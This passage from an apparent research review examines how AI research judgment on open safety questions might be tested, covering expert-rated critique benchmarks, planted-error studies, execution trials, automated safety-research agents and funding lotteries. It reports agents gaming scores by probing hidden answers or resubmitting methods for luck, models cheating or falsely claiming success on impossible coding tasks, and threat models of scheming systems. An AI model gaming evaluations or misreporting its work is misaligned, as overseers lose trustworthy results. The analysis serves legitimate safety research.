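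After discussion, the experts' scores were within 0.3 of one another on nearly every critique, and three large disagreements remained. In the first, each side found the other's reading of the text implausible. The second concerned the position that only interference by others can make a person unfree. The critique compared someone born without legs with someone whose government had removed their legs at birth, to test whether only the second is unfree to walk. Cooper gave this critique 0.35 and three others gave it 0.70 to 0.78, because they differed in how compelling they found the intuition. The third concerned a proposal to mix ethnic groups by force if housing quotas failed. The critique was that people have a right to choose where they live, and the experts disagreed about whether the proposal already accounted for the violation of that right. Their scores ran from 0.13 to 0.70.

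These cases show how disputes about conclusions can carry over into ratings of arguments. If a critique simply denies a contested belief that the position depends on, the expert has to take a side on that belief to rate the critique. Cooper and colleagues found this less common than disputes about interpretation. They also report that experts who held opposite views of one critique's conclusion agreed closely on its strength. Their theory predicts this, but it is a single case. They did not ask the same experts to rate conclusions, so it is unknown how much rating arguments instead improves agreement.

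The dataset also depends heavily on one person's judgment, since Cooper supplied 946 of the 1,458 ratings in the paper and about two thirds of those in the larger release. The cross-checks make it unlikely that her ratings are eccentric, but most of the checkers were her co-authors, and they all used the same rubric. That rubric includes some philosophical choices. For example, a critique gets no credit for strength by pointing out that most philosophers reject a view. This is reasonable when the aim is to judge arguments, but a funder with little time might be right to give weight to expert opinion. Cooper also rechecked the ratings on which she differed most from the strongest AI judges. This may have corrected real mistakes, but it would have missed mistakes that the models also made.

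### Style as a shortcut

In LMCA, model-written critiques are usually weak, and long critiques by Cooper and her colleagues are nearly always strong. A model could therefore score well by recognising who wrote a critique. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* examines this possibility with Qwen 3.6-27B, a fairly small open model. Before any special training, Qwen gave a score of 0.9 or higher to 29% of the model-written critiques that an expert had scored 0.1 or lower, and to 10% of the equally weak human-written ones. Fluent or confident writing may have raised its scores. The makers of LMCA had also used AI judges to select model-written critiques, partly for being hard to judge, so the weak ones are more deceptive than average.

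Training on the expert's ratings eliminated these extreme errors. On one split of the data, a longer training run with only 262 critiques cut the ranking error on new critiques from 0.111 to 0.053. Qwen also kept its improvement on reworded critiques, so it had not just memorised phrases. It might still have learned cues that remain after rewording, such as how many separate points a critique makes.

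The small amount of data is encouraging for anyone who wants an AI judge for open safety questions, because experts could rate a few hundred arguments in several weeks. But the labels came mostly from one expert, so Qwen may have learned that expert's standards along with general ones. If a developer then trained another model to score well with this judge, that model could also learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses instead of producing better arguments.

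### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

Cooper and colleagues combine three tests in the Conceptual Reasoning Index, weighting LMCA at 60% and ACCoRD and DTBench at 20% each.

ACCoRD (Assessment of Consistency in Conceptual Reasoning Domains) measures whether a model's beliefs are consistent with each other. Suppose one copy of a model gives a 30% chance that a future AI system will hide a goal, and another copy gives a 40% chance that it will both hide a goal and pass its safety tests. The second outcome requires the first, so it cannot be more likely. At least one of the answers must therefore be wrong by five percentage points or more, and anyone can see this without knowing anything about future AI systems. ACCoRD has 18 types of constraint on probabilities and preferences. Models generated almost 14,000 examples, and the index uses the 567 that Cooper and colleagues checked themselves.

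*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) proposes a related check that also needs no answer key. The tester asks a model to write something that meets a criterion, then calls the model again to judge whether the result meets it.

Failing consistency tests is good evidence against relying on a model for a subject, as Cooper and colleagues argue, but passing them is only weak evidence that its beliefs are true. A model that was certain no AI system would ever deceive anyone could satisfy every constraint and be dangerously wrong. Some constraints are also easy to satisfy by accident. A model that answered 50% to everything would never violate P(A) ≥ P(A and B), though it would break the rule that P(A and B) and P(A and not B) add up to P(A).

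DTBench (Decision Theory Benchmark) covers situations in which a choice is also evidence about what someone else has predicted or will do. In the classic case, Newcomb's problem, you can take a closed box alone or also take an open box containing a thousand dollars. A very reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box only if it expected you to take that box alone. Causal decision theory considers only what a choice brings about, so it recommends taking both boxes. Evidential decision theory also counts what the choice indicates, so it recommends taking only the closed box. Philosophers disagree about which theory is right but agree on what each recommends here. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports that DTBench has 407 questions with objectively correct answers, and that guessing would score 40% on them. Another 130 unscored questions cover a model's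 own attitudes, including whether it would take one box.

The index runs from 0 for random guessing to 100. LMCA's part of it is no longer the loss from the paper. According to Epoch AI, it is the correlation between a model's overall scores and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. Because the experts' ratings contain noise, Cooper and colleagues estimate that even an ideal judge would reach only about 85 on LMCA. An ideal model could score 100 on the other two tests, which puts the ceiling for the whole index at

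0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91

In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, 73.6 ± 2.1. Scores had risen roughly linearly since late 2024. Claude Fable 5 already answered 98% of the DTBench questions correctly, so almost all the remaining room for improvement is in LMCA and ACCoRD. Cooper and colleagues loosely expect the best models to approach LMCA's ceiling in about August 2027. From then on, researchers could no longer use the dataset to tell whether a model judges arguments better than the experts who rated them.

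Squaring the estimated ceiling of 0.85 gives a reliability of about 0.72 for the ratings, compared with about 0.3 for a single conference review. Arguments may therefore be much easier to judge than whole papers, in line with the theory. But LMCA mixes excellent critiques with very poor ones, which raises reliability. The raters had also discussed their larger disagreements. To isolate the effect of judging arguments, the same experts would have to rate both proposals and the objections to them, with a similar spread of quality in each.

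### Planted errors

Researchers can avoid relying on expert ratings by putting mistakes into a text and counting how many a judge finds. They know what the mistakes are because they planted them. In 1998 Fiona Godlee and colleagues took a paper that the *BMJ*, a medical journal, was about to publish, inserted eight errors and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who responded found an average of two. Nobody found more than five, and 16% found none. Hiding the authors' names from reviewers made no significant difference.

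*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) describes a larger trial that randomly assigned 607 *BMJ* reviewers to one of two kinds of training or to none. The trial used three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, reviewers found on average between 2.58 and 3.0 of the major errors. Training had little effect, and a review by Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, concluded that training may slightly improve how well reviewers detect errors.

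These counts somewhat understate what reviewers noticed, since a reviewer who has found two fatal flaws has little reason to list a third. But this can't fully explain the low counts, because Schroter and colleagues found that reviewers who did not recommend rejection, and so had no such reason to stop, spotted even fewer errors. Reviewers also miss basic faults. *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers* cites a study in which 68% of reviewers of a fictitious manuscript failed to notice that the results did not support the conclusions.

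Several reviewers find more errors than one, but they can still miss many. If each of three reviewers finds 30% of the errors and their misses are unrelated, together they find 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. They would find fewer if they tended to miss the same ones. Researchers can measure this overlap directly by planting errors, but not from agreement between ratings.

In a small early test of an AI judge in 2023, Ryan Liu and Nihar Shah wrote 13 short computer science papers with one deliberate error in each, and GPT-4 found the error in seven. They also wrote ten pairs of abstracts, with one abstract in each pair clearly better than the other, and GPT-4 misjudged six pairs. Finding a fault and weighing it against a paper's merits are apparently separate skills. In TASTE, too, models noticed novelty but gave it little weight in their choices. A model could therefore score well on planted errors,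 or on LMCA, and still choose badly between whole projects.

AI judges have done better on computer code. In 2024 Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI had contractors insert subtle bugs into programs, and found that models caught more of them than people paid to review code did. The models also reported bugs that did not exist. A judge that objects to everything will find every planted error, so a test has to count false alarms as well. False alarms are hard to count in research papers, because the original text may contain mistakes that nobody planted, and a judge that finds one deserves credit. One remedy is to show a judge the original and the altered version separately and check whether it gives the altered one a lower score.

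A more serious worry is that planted errors may be unlike real ones. Altering one passage may leave a contradiction elsewhere in the paper, which a model could notice without understanding the science. McAleese and colleagues checked for this by testing their models on naturally occurring bugs, and graders preferred the models' critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. Results for published science were much worse. In 2025 Guijin Son and colleagues collected 83 papers with 91 errors serious enough to have led to a correction or retraction. The best model they tested, OpenAI's o3, found 21% of the errors, and only 6% of the problems it reported were among the 91. Current models are far more capable than o3, so these figures are better evidence of the task's difficulty than of what AI judges can do now.

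Planted errors, and even real ones, can only test for mistakes that somebody has recognised. A tester can plant a miscalculated average in a paper on an open safety question, but the paper may also depend on a false assumption that the whole field shares, which no tester would know to plant. The closest substitute would be arguments that experts once accepted and later abandoned, although a model has probably read how those debates turned out.

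## Trials that act on the judgment

The most direct way to test whether a judge chooses good projects is to carry out the ones it recommends. An AI and a group of experts each choose research projects, other researchers carry them out, and graders compare the results without knowing who chose what. Supporters think the results of a choice reveal the quality of the judgment behind it. Experts need not agree about the proposals, and a judge with unusual preferences gets full credit if those preferences lead to better research. Unlike most forecasting tests, such a trial also tests the choice of what to investigate. But the graders must be able to recognise good research, and they can't compare the results until the projects are finished.

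### Carrying out the ideas

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) started by evaluating proposals alone. They paid 49 researchers who study language models to write one proposal each for a new way of prompting a model. An AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote proposals on the same seven topics. It generated 4,000 candidates per topic, of which only about 200 were distinct, and ranked the distinct ones by comparing them in pairs. A language model then rewrote every proposal in the same style, and 79 researchers reviewed them blind.

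The reviewers gave the AI's ideas an average of 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84. The overall scores, 4.85 and 4.68, did not differ significantly. The human ideas were probably not the writers' best, since 37 of the 49 thought of theirs on the spot.

The study also includes a small comparison of human and AI selection. One of the researchers picked 49 proposals by hand from the AI system's output, and only 17 of them were in the system's own top 49. Reviewers scored the hand-picked set higher overall, 5.34 against 4.85. This is some evidence that human judgment was better, but it comes from one person's choices, and the reviewers saw only proposals.

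In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested whether such scores hold up by having 43 researchers carry out proposals from the first study. Each researcher named some familiar topics and received a random, anonymous proposal on one of them. They could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. They spent 103 hours on average and handed in their code and a short paper. Another 58 researchers then reviewed the projects blind, with four or five reviews for each project.

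| Average score (1–10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. The AI ideas also ended up with lower scores on all four, but with 24 AI projects and 19 human ones, those final differences could be due to chance.

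Reviewers of the proposals had often assumed that a method would work, while reviewers of the finished projects could see when it barely beat simple prompting, used too much computing power or lacked a proper comparison. One AI proposal had won praise for planning a study with native speakers of several languages. The researcher who carried it out used an AI judge instead, and a reviewer then criticised the lack of human evaluation. Six AI proposals lost a planned human evaluation in this way, but excluding those proposals did not change the results.

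Luck probably exaggerated the fall in the AI ideas' scores. The 24 AI ideas that researchers carried out had started with an average of 6.00 for expected effectiveness, while the two full sets of 49 AI proposals had averaged 5.48 and 5.57. The 19 human ideas had started slightly below the average for their set (4.83 against 5.10). When scores are noisy, unusually high ones tend to fall when new reviewers score the same ideas. Measured from the full sets' averages, the AI ideas' effectiveness scores fell about 1.0 to 1.1 points more than the human ideas' scores, which is less than the published 1.8 but still a large gap.

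Si and colleagues also checked whether the proposals reviewers liked best became the best projects. The correlation between overall scores before and after execution was 0.16 for human ideas and −0.09 for AI ideas. With samples this small, the margin of error is at least 0.4 either way, so reviewers may have had some ability to rank proposals within each group. But they clearly misjudged how the two groups compared, and a funder relying on their scores would have favoured the AI ideas. Any test that scores models against experts' opinions of unexecuted proposals, as TASTE does, could have the same problem. The AI ideas came from a 2024 model and are no guide to what current models would propose.

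### Automated safety researchers

Two trials from 2026 compared AI agents with people on safety research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose ten kinds of misbehaviour that public benchmarks can measure, such as deception and giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs. Teams of five agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, looked for ways to train each one out of small models. An agent proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour, received a score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. The score was the share of the gap between the untrained model and perfect behaviour that the method closed. Methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities were disqualified.

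For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours for each idea, which Chen and colleagues then implemented. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake it. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans closed 20%.

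The humans never saw a score and could not revise their ideas, while the agents tried about 150 methods per failure. Picking the highest of 150 noisy scores also favours the agents. If all the methods were equally good, the top score would overstate its method's quality by about 2.6 standard deviations of the noise, compared with about one for the best of four human ideas. Noise is unlikely to explain a lead of 85% to 20%, but the lead could come from trying more methods rather than from choosing better ones. Chen and colleagues do not treat the result as a direct comparison.

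A second experiment in the same paper comes closer to testing judgment. Chen and colleagues started 30 new runs from the human ideas and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. Agents given a human idea had to try it first but could then drop it, so a bad start did little harm. The result suggests that a good first choice matters little when each attempt takes half an hour and returns a score, but it is much weaker evidence about projects that take a year.

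The other trial is Anthropic's attempt to train a strong model with guidance from a weaker one, in which Claude agents scored 0.97 and human researchers scored 0.23. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that the two humans spent their seven days tuning four existing methods. The nine agents worked for a combined 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000, and could invent their own methods. Again, the trial compared two ways of working that differed in more than judgment.

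It still offers some evidence about judgment. The agents succeeded in several directions the researchers had expected to fail. But AI judgment did badly without feedback. When Claude generated a large pool of specific ideas in advance, the agents made much less progress than when they started from vague directions and tested as they went. Many ideas that sounded principled did not work. Variety also mattered. According to Anthropic, agents without separate starting directions soon settled on similar ideas and reached only about three times the human score.

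Both trials depend on a measurable target that people had to choose. Agents in both tried to raise their scores illegitimately. In the weak-to-strong trial, some worked out hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier result.

The trials also give some evidence of how well their targets stood in for the real goal. Chen and colleagues' best methods also improved results on a benchmark the agents never saw and on larger models. The best weak-to-strong method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, neither of which the agents had worked on, but gave no clear gain on a production model. These trials support letting agents search for solutions once people have settled on a trustworthy measure, but they do not test whether an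 agent could choose that measure.

### Experiments in live peer review

Conferences have tested AI on a much larger scale, though in a more limited role. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial at ICLR 2025, reported in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* They selected about half of the conference's 44,831 reviews to receive private AI feedback on vague criticism, apparent misunderstandings and rude remarks. Of the reviewers who received feedback, 27% revised their reviews, compared with 9% of the control group. Researchers who compared 100 revised reviews with the originals, without knowing which was which, preferred the revised version 89% of the time. Those 100 came from reviews that adopted most of the suggestions, so the figure does not describe the average effect.

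The conference accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one review in the feedback group and 30.8% of other papers, a difference that was not significant. Even a significant difference would be hard to interpret, because nobody knows which acceptances were correct. The trial shows that AI feedback can make reviews clearer, but the AI did not evaluate the papers themselves, and the trial did not measure whether the conference chose better ones.

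AAAI-26, another large AI conference, went further and added an AI review to each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports 5,834 survey responses from authors and committee members, who rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria, with the largest advantage in finding technical errors. But the most common complaint in the written comments was that the AI judged novelty and significance poorly. Only 14% of the committee members who responded said the AI review had changed their view of a paper.

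Every paper at the conference got an AI review, so there was no control group to show how the decisions would have differed without AI reviews. People also chose whether to respond. They knew which reviews were the AI's, a problem that a blind comparison, such as one by King and Worthington, avoids.

The AI reviews at AAAI-26 contained no scores or recommendations, so the pilot did not test whether an AI could select papers. There is some reason to doubt that it could. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) describes asking six OpenAI models to review 137 papers from a conference that had accepted fewer than a quarter of its submissions. Four of the models accepted nearly all the papers. The other two, including GPT-5, on which the AAAI system ran, accepted about two thirds. A lenient reviewer can still rank papers well, but a conference with a limited programme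 could not use these verdicts alone to choose its papers.

Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, report a randomised trial at ICML 2026. Some reviewers had to work without language models, and others could use them to understand papers and polish their writing. Neither policy allowed reviewers to use a model to assess a paper. Acceptance rates under the two policies were 27.0% and 26.5%. In a survey afterwards, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using a language model anyway, which would hide part of any effect. *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (2026) describes a trial that sent preprint authors AI feedback and tracked whether they revised their papers. None of these experiments used an AI's judgment to decide which research went ahead.

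### Lotteries and funding lines

A funder can test judgment without handing over its decisions. In a partial lottery, reviewers reject the weak proposals and sometimes select a few outstanding ones for funding, and the funder draws lots among the rest. New Zealand's Health Research Council has used a lottery for its Explorer Grants since 2013, and the Swiss National Science Foundation draws lots when its panels cannot choose between proposals near the funding cutoff. Ferric Fang and Arturo Casadevall argued for such a system in 2016.

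A lottery can also test the judgment of experts and an AI. Before the draw, the fund would ask both to score every proposal entered. Chance alone decides who gets the money, so the scores can't influence which projects go ahead. The fund could later check whose scores better predicted the results of the winning projects. This would avoid the main weakness of the NIH studies, in which reviewers' scores helped determine which projects were funded and therefore which results could be observed.

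The UK AI Security Institute's alignment fund awarded 60 grants from a shortlist of 101 proposals. Suppose it had funded 30 outright, rejected 21 and awarded the last 30 grants by lottery among the other 50. With 30 winners, the correlation between a judge's scores and the outcomes would have a standard error of about 0.19. One round could not distinguish a judge with a true correlation of 0.1 from one with 0.3, so the fund would have to combine several rounds or share data with other funders. The result would also apply only to the middle of the pool, although that is where judgment is most useful.

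A regression discontinuity design compares projects just above and just below the funding line, and does not require a lottery. Applicants close to the line are nearly alike, so any sudden difference in their later work probably comes from the money. Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren used this method in 2011 and found that an NIH grant led to about one extra publication over five years. In 2018, Thijs Bol and colleagues found that young Dutch researchers just above the line won more than twice as much later funding as those just below it. Winning one grant evidently helps people win others, so a funded project's later success is not purely a sign of its quality.

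The method measures the effect of funding on applicants near the funding line, but does not show whether the ranking was right. To test an AI, a safety fund would have it score the applications in secret while experts decided which to fund. If the AI's judgment added something, funding would make a bigger difference to the applicants it rated highly than to the others near the line. The fund would have to stick to its line, because funding favourites from just below it would make the applicants on either side differ in more than money. Arthur Goldberger calculated in 1972 that, under simple assumptions, this design needs about 2.75 times as many cases as a randomised trial. Few safety funds have enough applications close to the line.

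### How many projects a trial needs

A full trial would let the judges choose which projects are done. Suppose a fund randomly divides a large pool of safety proposals into three groups. An AI picks projects from the first group, experts pick from the second, and the fund picks at random from the third as a baseline. Researchers carry out all the chosen projects, and graders score the results without knowing how each project was chosen.

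The number of projects depends on how small a difference the fund wants to detect. Differences are usually expressed in standard deviations, the typical spread of quality among projects. A difference of 0.3 standard deviations means that a random project from the better group would beat one from the other group about 58% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none, each group needs

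n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.3² = about 174 projects

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. The calculation assumes that graders measure quality perfectly. If their ratings have a reliability of 0.5, about what two or three conference reviewers per project would provide, half the variation in scores is noise. The difference then shrinks to 0.3 × √0.5, or 0.21 standard deviations of the ratings, and each group needs about 349 projects, or 1,047 across the three groups. By the same formula, the 43 projects that Si and colleagues completed are enough to reliably detect only differences of about 0.86 standard deviations or more in the final scores.

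Even a difference of 0.3 standard deviations may be optimistic for a comparison of AI with experts. A judge who picks the top fifth of a pool raises the average quality of the chosen projects by about 1.4 standard deviations times the correlation between the judge's scores and true quality. If that correlation is 0.2 for the experts and 0.3 for the AI, the experts' choices beat a lottery by 0.28 standard deviations and the AI's by 0.42. Detecting that difference of 0.14 would take about 800 projects per group, even with perfect grading.

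The fund could compare the judges using far fewer projects by having both choose from the same pool and looking only at the projects on which they disagree. Projects on both lists cannot show which judge is better. In the first study by Si and colleagues, 32 of the 49 hand-picked proposals were not on the AI system's own list. With that much overlap, an average difference of 0.3 across the full lists would become 0.46 among the projects that differ. The fund would then need about 74 of these projects from each list, instead of 174.

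### Cost, delay and who grades the results

Si and colleagues paid researchers $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, and reviewers $50 per review, which comes to about $2,900 per project. At that price, 522 projects (three groups of 174) would cost $1.5 million. But their projects were small prompting studies done at low wages. At the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers, the same work would cost about $8 million. If each project took four months, as in Anthropic's fellowship, the trial would need more than 2,000 months of work.

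AI agents could carry out the projects more cheaply. An hour of an agent's work in the weak-to-strong trial cost about $22, including computing. However, if agents did the work badly, good ideas would fail along with bad ones, and the trial might favor whichever judge preferred projects that are easy for agents. In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents handled the engineering but misread their own results.

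Delay is a problem for any trial of a product that changes every few months. The AI ideas that Si and colleagues tested came from a model released in June 2024, and the results appeared a year later. By the time a three-year safety project ends, the model that chose it may no longer be in use. A fund could have newer models score the original proposals, provided it had kept the results out of their training data.

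The hardest problem is that experts usually grade the outcomes. If the graders share the tastes of the experts who chose projects, they may prefer those projects even when the AI's are just as good. Hiding who chose each project does not prevent this, because the graders prefer the kind of work, not the person. Suppose AI and experts choose equally good projects, but the experts' choices are half a standard deviation closer to the graders' taste. If that taste accounts for 20% of the variance in grades, the experts will appear to win by 0.5 × √0.2, or 0.22 standard deviations, and a larger trial would only make this false result look more certain.

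Carrying out the projects reduces the circularity but does not remove it. The reviewers in the execution trial came from much the same population as those who had liked the AI's proposals, yet they gave the finished projects lower scores, so the results influenced them. AI graders would introduce a different bias. *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026) reports that AI judges can systematically favour AI-assisted proposals that people rate as no better than others. A fund could use graders from several research traditions and also measure outcomes that do not depend on opinion, such as whether another team can reproduce the result or whether a developer's later tests confirm that a safety method works on current systems.

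## Why these tests may not reach open safety questions

Most tests of research judgment need people who can recognise good work, and the rest need questions whose answers will soon be known. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue that neither is available for some of the most important judgments in AI safety. If they are right, a model could score well on every available test and still lead a developer to believe a dangerous system is safe.

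### Approval without correctness

Bowkis and colleagues imagine a company that uses its current AI agents, alongside human researchers, to find out whether its next system is safe. The work ends in an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next system is not scheming, meaning not pursuing a hidden goal. If the estimate is reassuring, the company deploys the system, which then helps to assess its own successor. Bowkis and colleagues assume that the agents are not sabotaging the research, and ask whether honest mistakes alone could make the assessment badly wrong.

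The danger comes from fuzzy tasks on which human judgment is systematically flawed, such as deciding which lines of research to fund or how much an experiment on a small model reveals about a far more capable one. If reviewers share a mistaken view on such a task, agents trained on their approval will learn it, and a larger panel of reviewers will approve it too. Structured discussion, as in the Delphi method, may help, but Bowkis and colleagues think it is unlikely to be enough.

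Human scientists have made shared mistakes that lasted for decades. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, although they had no good evidence for it. They gave up the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special theory of relativity in 1905. That mistake did little harm, and physicists kept testing the idea. But a company that trusts an over-optimistic safety assessment may release a dangerous system before anyone finds the error.

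This argument is weaker for today's systems, because developers release models often and learn from how they misbehave. Bowkis and colleagues agree that misbehaviour in current models is often easy to catch, because the models write out their intentions or act in obviously deceptive ways. The argument applies fully only to a system that can hide its aims and do serious harm. Until then, developers get feedback, but they have to judge how much of it will still apply to such a system, which is another fuzzy task.

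### Why an AI's mistakes may be harder to spot

People also make mistakes on these tasks, so the case against delegating them to AI depends on whether an AI's mistakes are more serious or harder to spot. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect reviewers to miss more of an AI's mistakes than of a person's.

- Training rewards agents for work that human judges approve of. Mistakes that judges notice become rarer, and the ones they overlook remain.
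- Agents may make mistakes that no human colleague would. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under test that it is in a test. The mistake is easy to fix, but reviewers are not in the habit of looking for it.
- Copies of one model share their weights and training data, so their mistakes are more alike than those of different people.
- Agents produce far more research than people do. Reviewers have less time for each piece, and connections between pieces are harder to see.
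- A solution for very capable systems may depend on arguments that people cannot follow at all.

The best-documented of these reasons is that AI systems make similar mistakes. The scientific agents that Tu and colleagues tested agreed more with one another than with the measurements. On the pressure to please judges, Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. These tests show that models may fake success when they cannot achieve it, but not that the faking goes unnoticed, since the testers caught these cases. The worry about arguments beyond human understanding is a prediction about future systems.

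Some of these reasons also give grounds for hope. A mistake that looks strange to a person may be obvious to a model from another company, and cheap AI labour could be used for more checking as well as more research. Bowkis and colleagues do not compare how many mistakes reviewers miss in safety research done by humans and by AI, so the size of the difference is a guess.

### Ten papers that share an assumption

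An assessment can also be wrong even when every paper behind it is careful. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each with some evidence that a new system is not scheming. All ten assume the persona selection model, the theory that training selects one of the many characters a language model can play. Anyone who treats the papers as independent evidence will be far too confident.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how large the error can be. Suppose a company starts by giving scheming a 50% chance, and each paper's result is twice as likely if the system is not scheming. Ten independent results would bring the odds down to 1 to 1,024, a probability of about 0.1%. But suppose that, given everything the company knows, there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong and the results mean nothing. The probability of scheming is then

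0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.051

or about 5%, some fifty times higher. An eleventh paper based on the same theory would barely reduce it.

Real bodies of research are harder to analyze, because researchers may not know which assumptions their papers share. The connections between papers can also change suddenly. If a new system learned to manipulate its own training, every paper that had ruled this out would fail at once. Asking an agent to pick the few most important papers would simplify the calculation, but the company would then depend on the agent's choice.

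Tests that score one proposal, forecast or critique at a time do not measure this skill. Even the consistency tests in the Conceptual Reasoning Index check only whether a model's probabilities are consistent with each other, so a model that wrongly treated all ten papers as independent could pass them. Bowkis and colleagues suggest asking agents to forecast sets of related events, which would show whether the agents account for how the events are related.

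### Do safety experts have reliable intuitions?

Psychologists have studied when to trust an expert's judgment without checking it. Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition, while Gary Klein studied professionals whose intuitions were impressively good. They expected to disagree, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they agreed that trustworthy intuition requires an environment regular enough to predict and an opportunity for the expert to learn its regularities. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, similarly require a predictable task and immediate, accurate feedback.

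Nurses in neonatal intensive care can meet these conditions. Some could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, although at first they could not explain how. Kahneman's early work as a psychologist in the Israeli army, assessing candidates for officer training, did not meet the conditions. He felt sure he could tell how each candidate would perform, and he stayed sure even after reports from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value. He called this the illusion of validity.

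Safety researchers probably meet the conditions for developing good judgment in part of their work. Someone who trains small models every week soon learns whether an experiment worked, and may develop a good sense of which surprising results are bugs. But nobody has seen whether a line of research reduces the danger from systems that do not exist yet. The patterns researchers learn may also change with each generation of models.

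Researchers quickly hear what colleagues, reviewers and funders think, but this feedback teaches them to predict approval. It can even confirm mistakes. The psychologist Robin Hogarth gave the example of an early twentieth-century doctor who seemed to foresee which patients would develop typhoid. The doctor examined their tongues without washing his hands, so he was spreading the disease himself. Similarly, a respected scientist who backs a topic may attract money and talented people to it, and its growth will then seem to prove the scientist right.

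When performance is hard to measure, Kahneman and Klein accept a profession's own opinion of who its experts are, but only if its members agree and there is evidence that their agreement reflects real success. The researchers who rated proposals for TASTE agreed barely more often than chance before discussion, and nobody yet knows whether the proposals they preferred would have made AI safer. Without feedback on whether such proposals improve safety, more years of experience would not have helped them much.

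Kahneman and Klein also found that people's confidence doesn't reliably indicate their accuracy. This is a problem for TASTE, which keeps only strongly held preferences. Baig and colleagues can answer that these preferences agreed better with other researchers' views, but researchers who learned from the same colleagues could be confident and wrong together. The scientists in *SciPredict* knew which of their forecasts to trust, but they work in fields where experiments regularly correct them.

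If safety experts' intuitions are unreliable, a model does not need very good judgment to match them. That unreliability also makes it hard to tell whether the model is any better.

### Does skill on checkable questions carry over?

Developers could avoid the experts' weaknesses by training a model on questions with known answers and hoping that its skill carries over to open ones. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of a developer who wants a model to design experiments that reveal whether another model is honest. The developer might train the first model to predict the results of existing honesty tests. The two tasks look alike, and predicting the results might teach it what drives a model's behaviour. But if the existing tests measure honesty badly, it will have learned to predict the results of bad tests.

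Models perform unevenly. The technology news site QbitAI reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics. But most models scored close to chance on TASTE. Cooper and colleagues cite a similar finding by METR from early 2026, that agents had significantly worse judgment than human experts but were exceptionally strong where progress is easy to verify and many approaches are easy to try. Opus 5.5 has since beaten experts at choosing experiments, but on tasks of that kind.

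A gap also appears when one benchmark measures both kinds of skill. *EurekaBench* (Geng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 26 unsolved or partly solved problems from six sciences. An agent ran experiments in a simulator for up to four hours, then submitted a mechanism to explain what it had seen. Geng and colleagues measured how well each mechanism predicted new data. They also had two AI judges decide which of 306 insights, chosen with scientists in each field, could be derived from the mechanism.

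| | Predictive accuracy | Insights supported |
|---|---|---|
| Human scientists' mechanisms | 48.8% | 69.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 47.4% | 42.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47.4% | 29.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 42.9% | 36.2% |

Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra predicted equally well, and almost as well as the human mechanisms, but their insight scores differed by 13 points. The comparison with humans favours the humans, because many of the insights came from their own published work and they were not limited to four hours. The difference between the two agents is harder to dismiss, and a developer who knew only their predictive accuracy would have had no reason to prefer either.

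Jaffe and Sherburn ran a more direct test by hiding the score. In four of their machine-learning tasks, they told the model that a score existed but not how they calculated it, and withheld the data it would normally have used to check its progress. On their measure of efficiency, where 1 equals the best human expert, Opus 5 fell from 1.12 to 0.54 without the score, and the older Opus 4.5 fell from 0.14 to 0.057.

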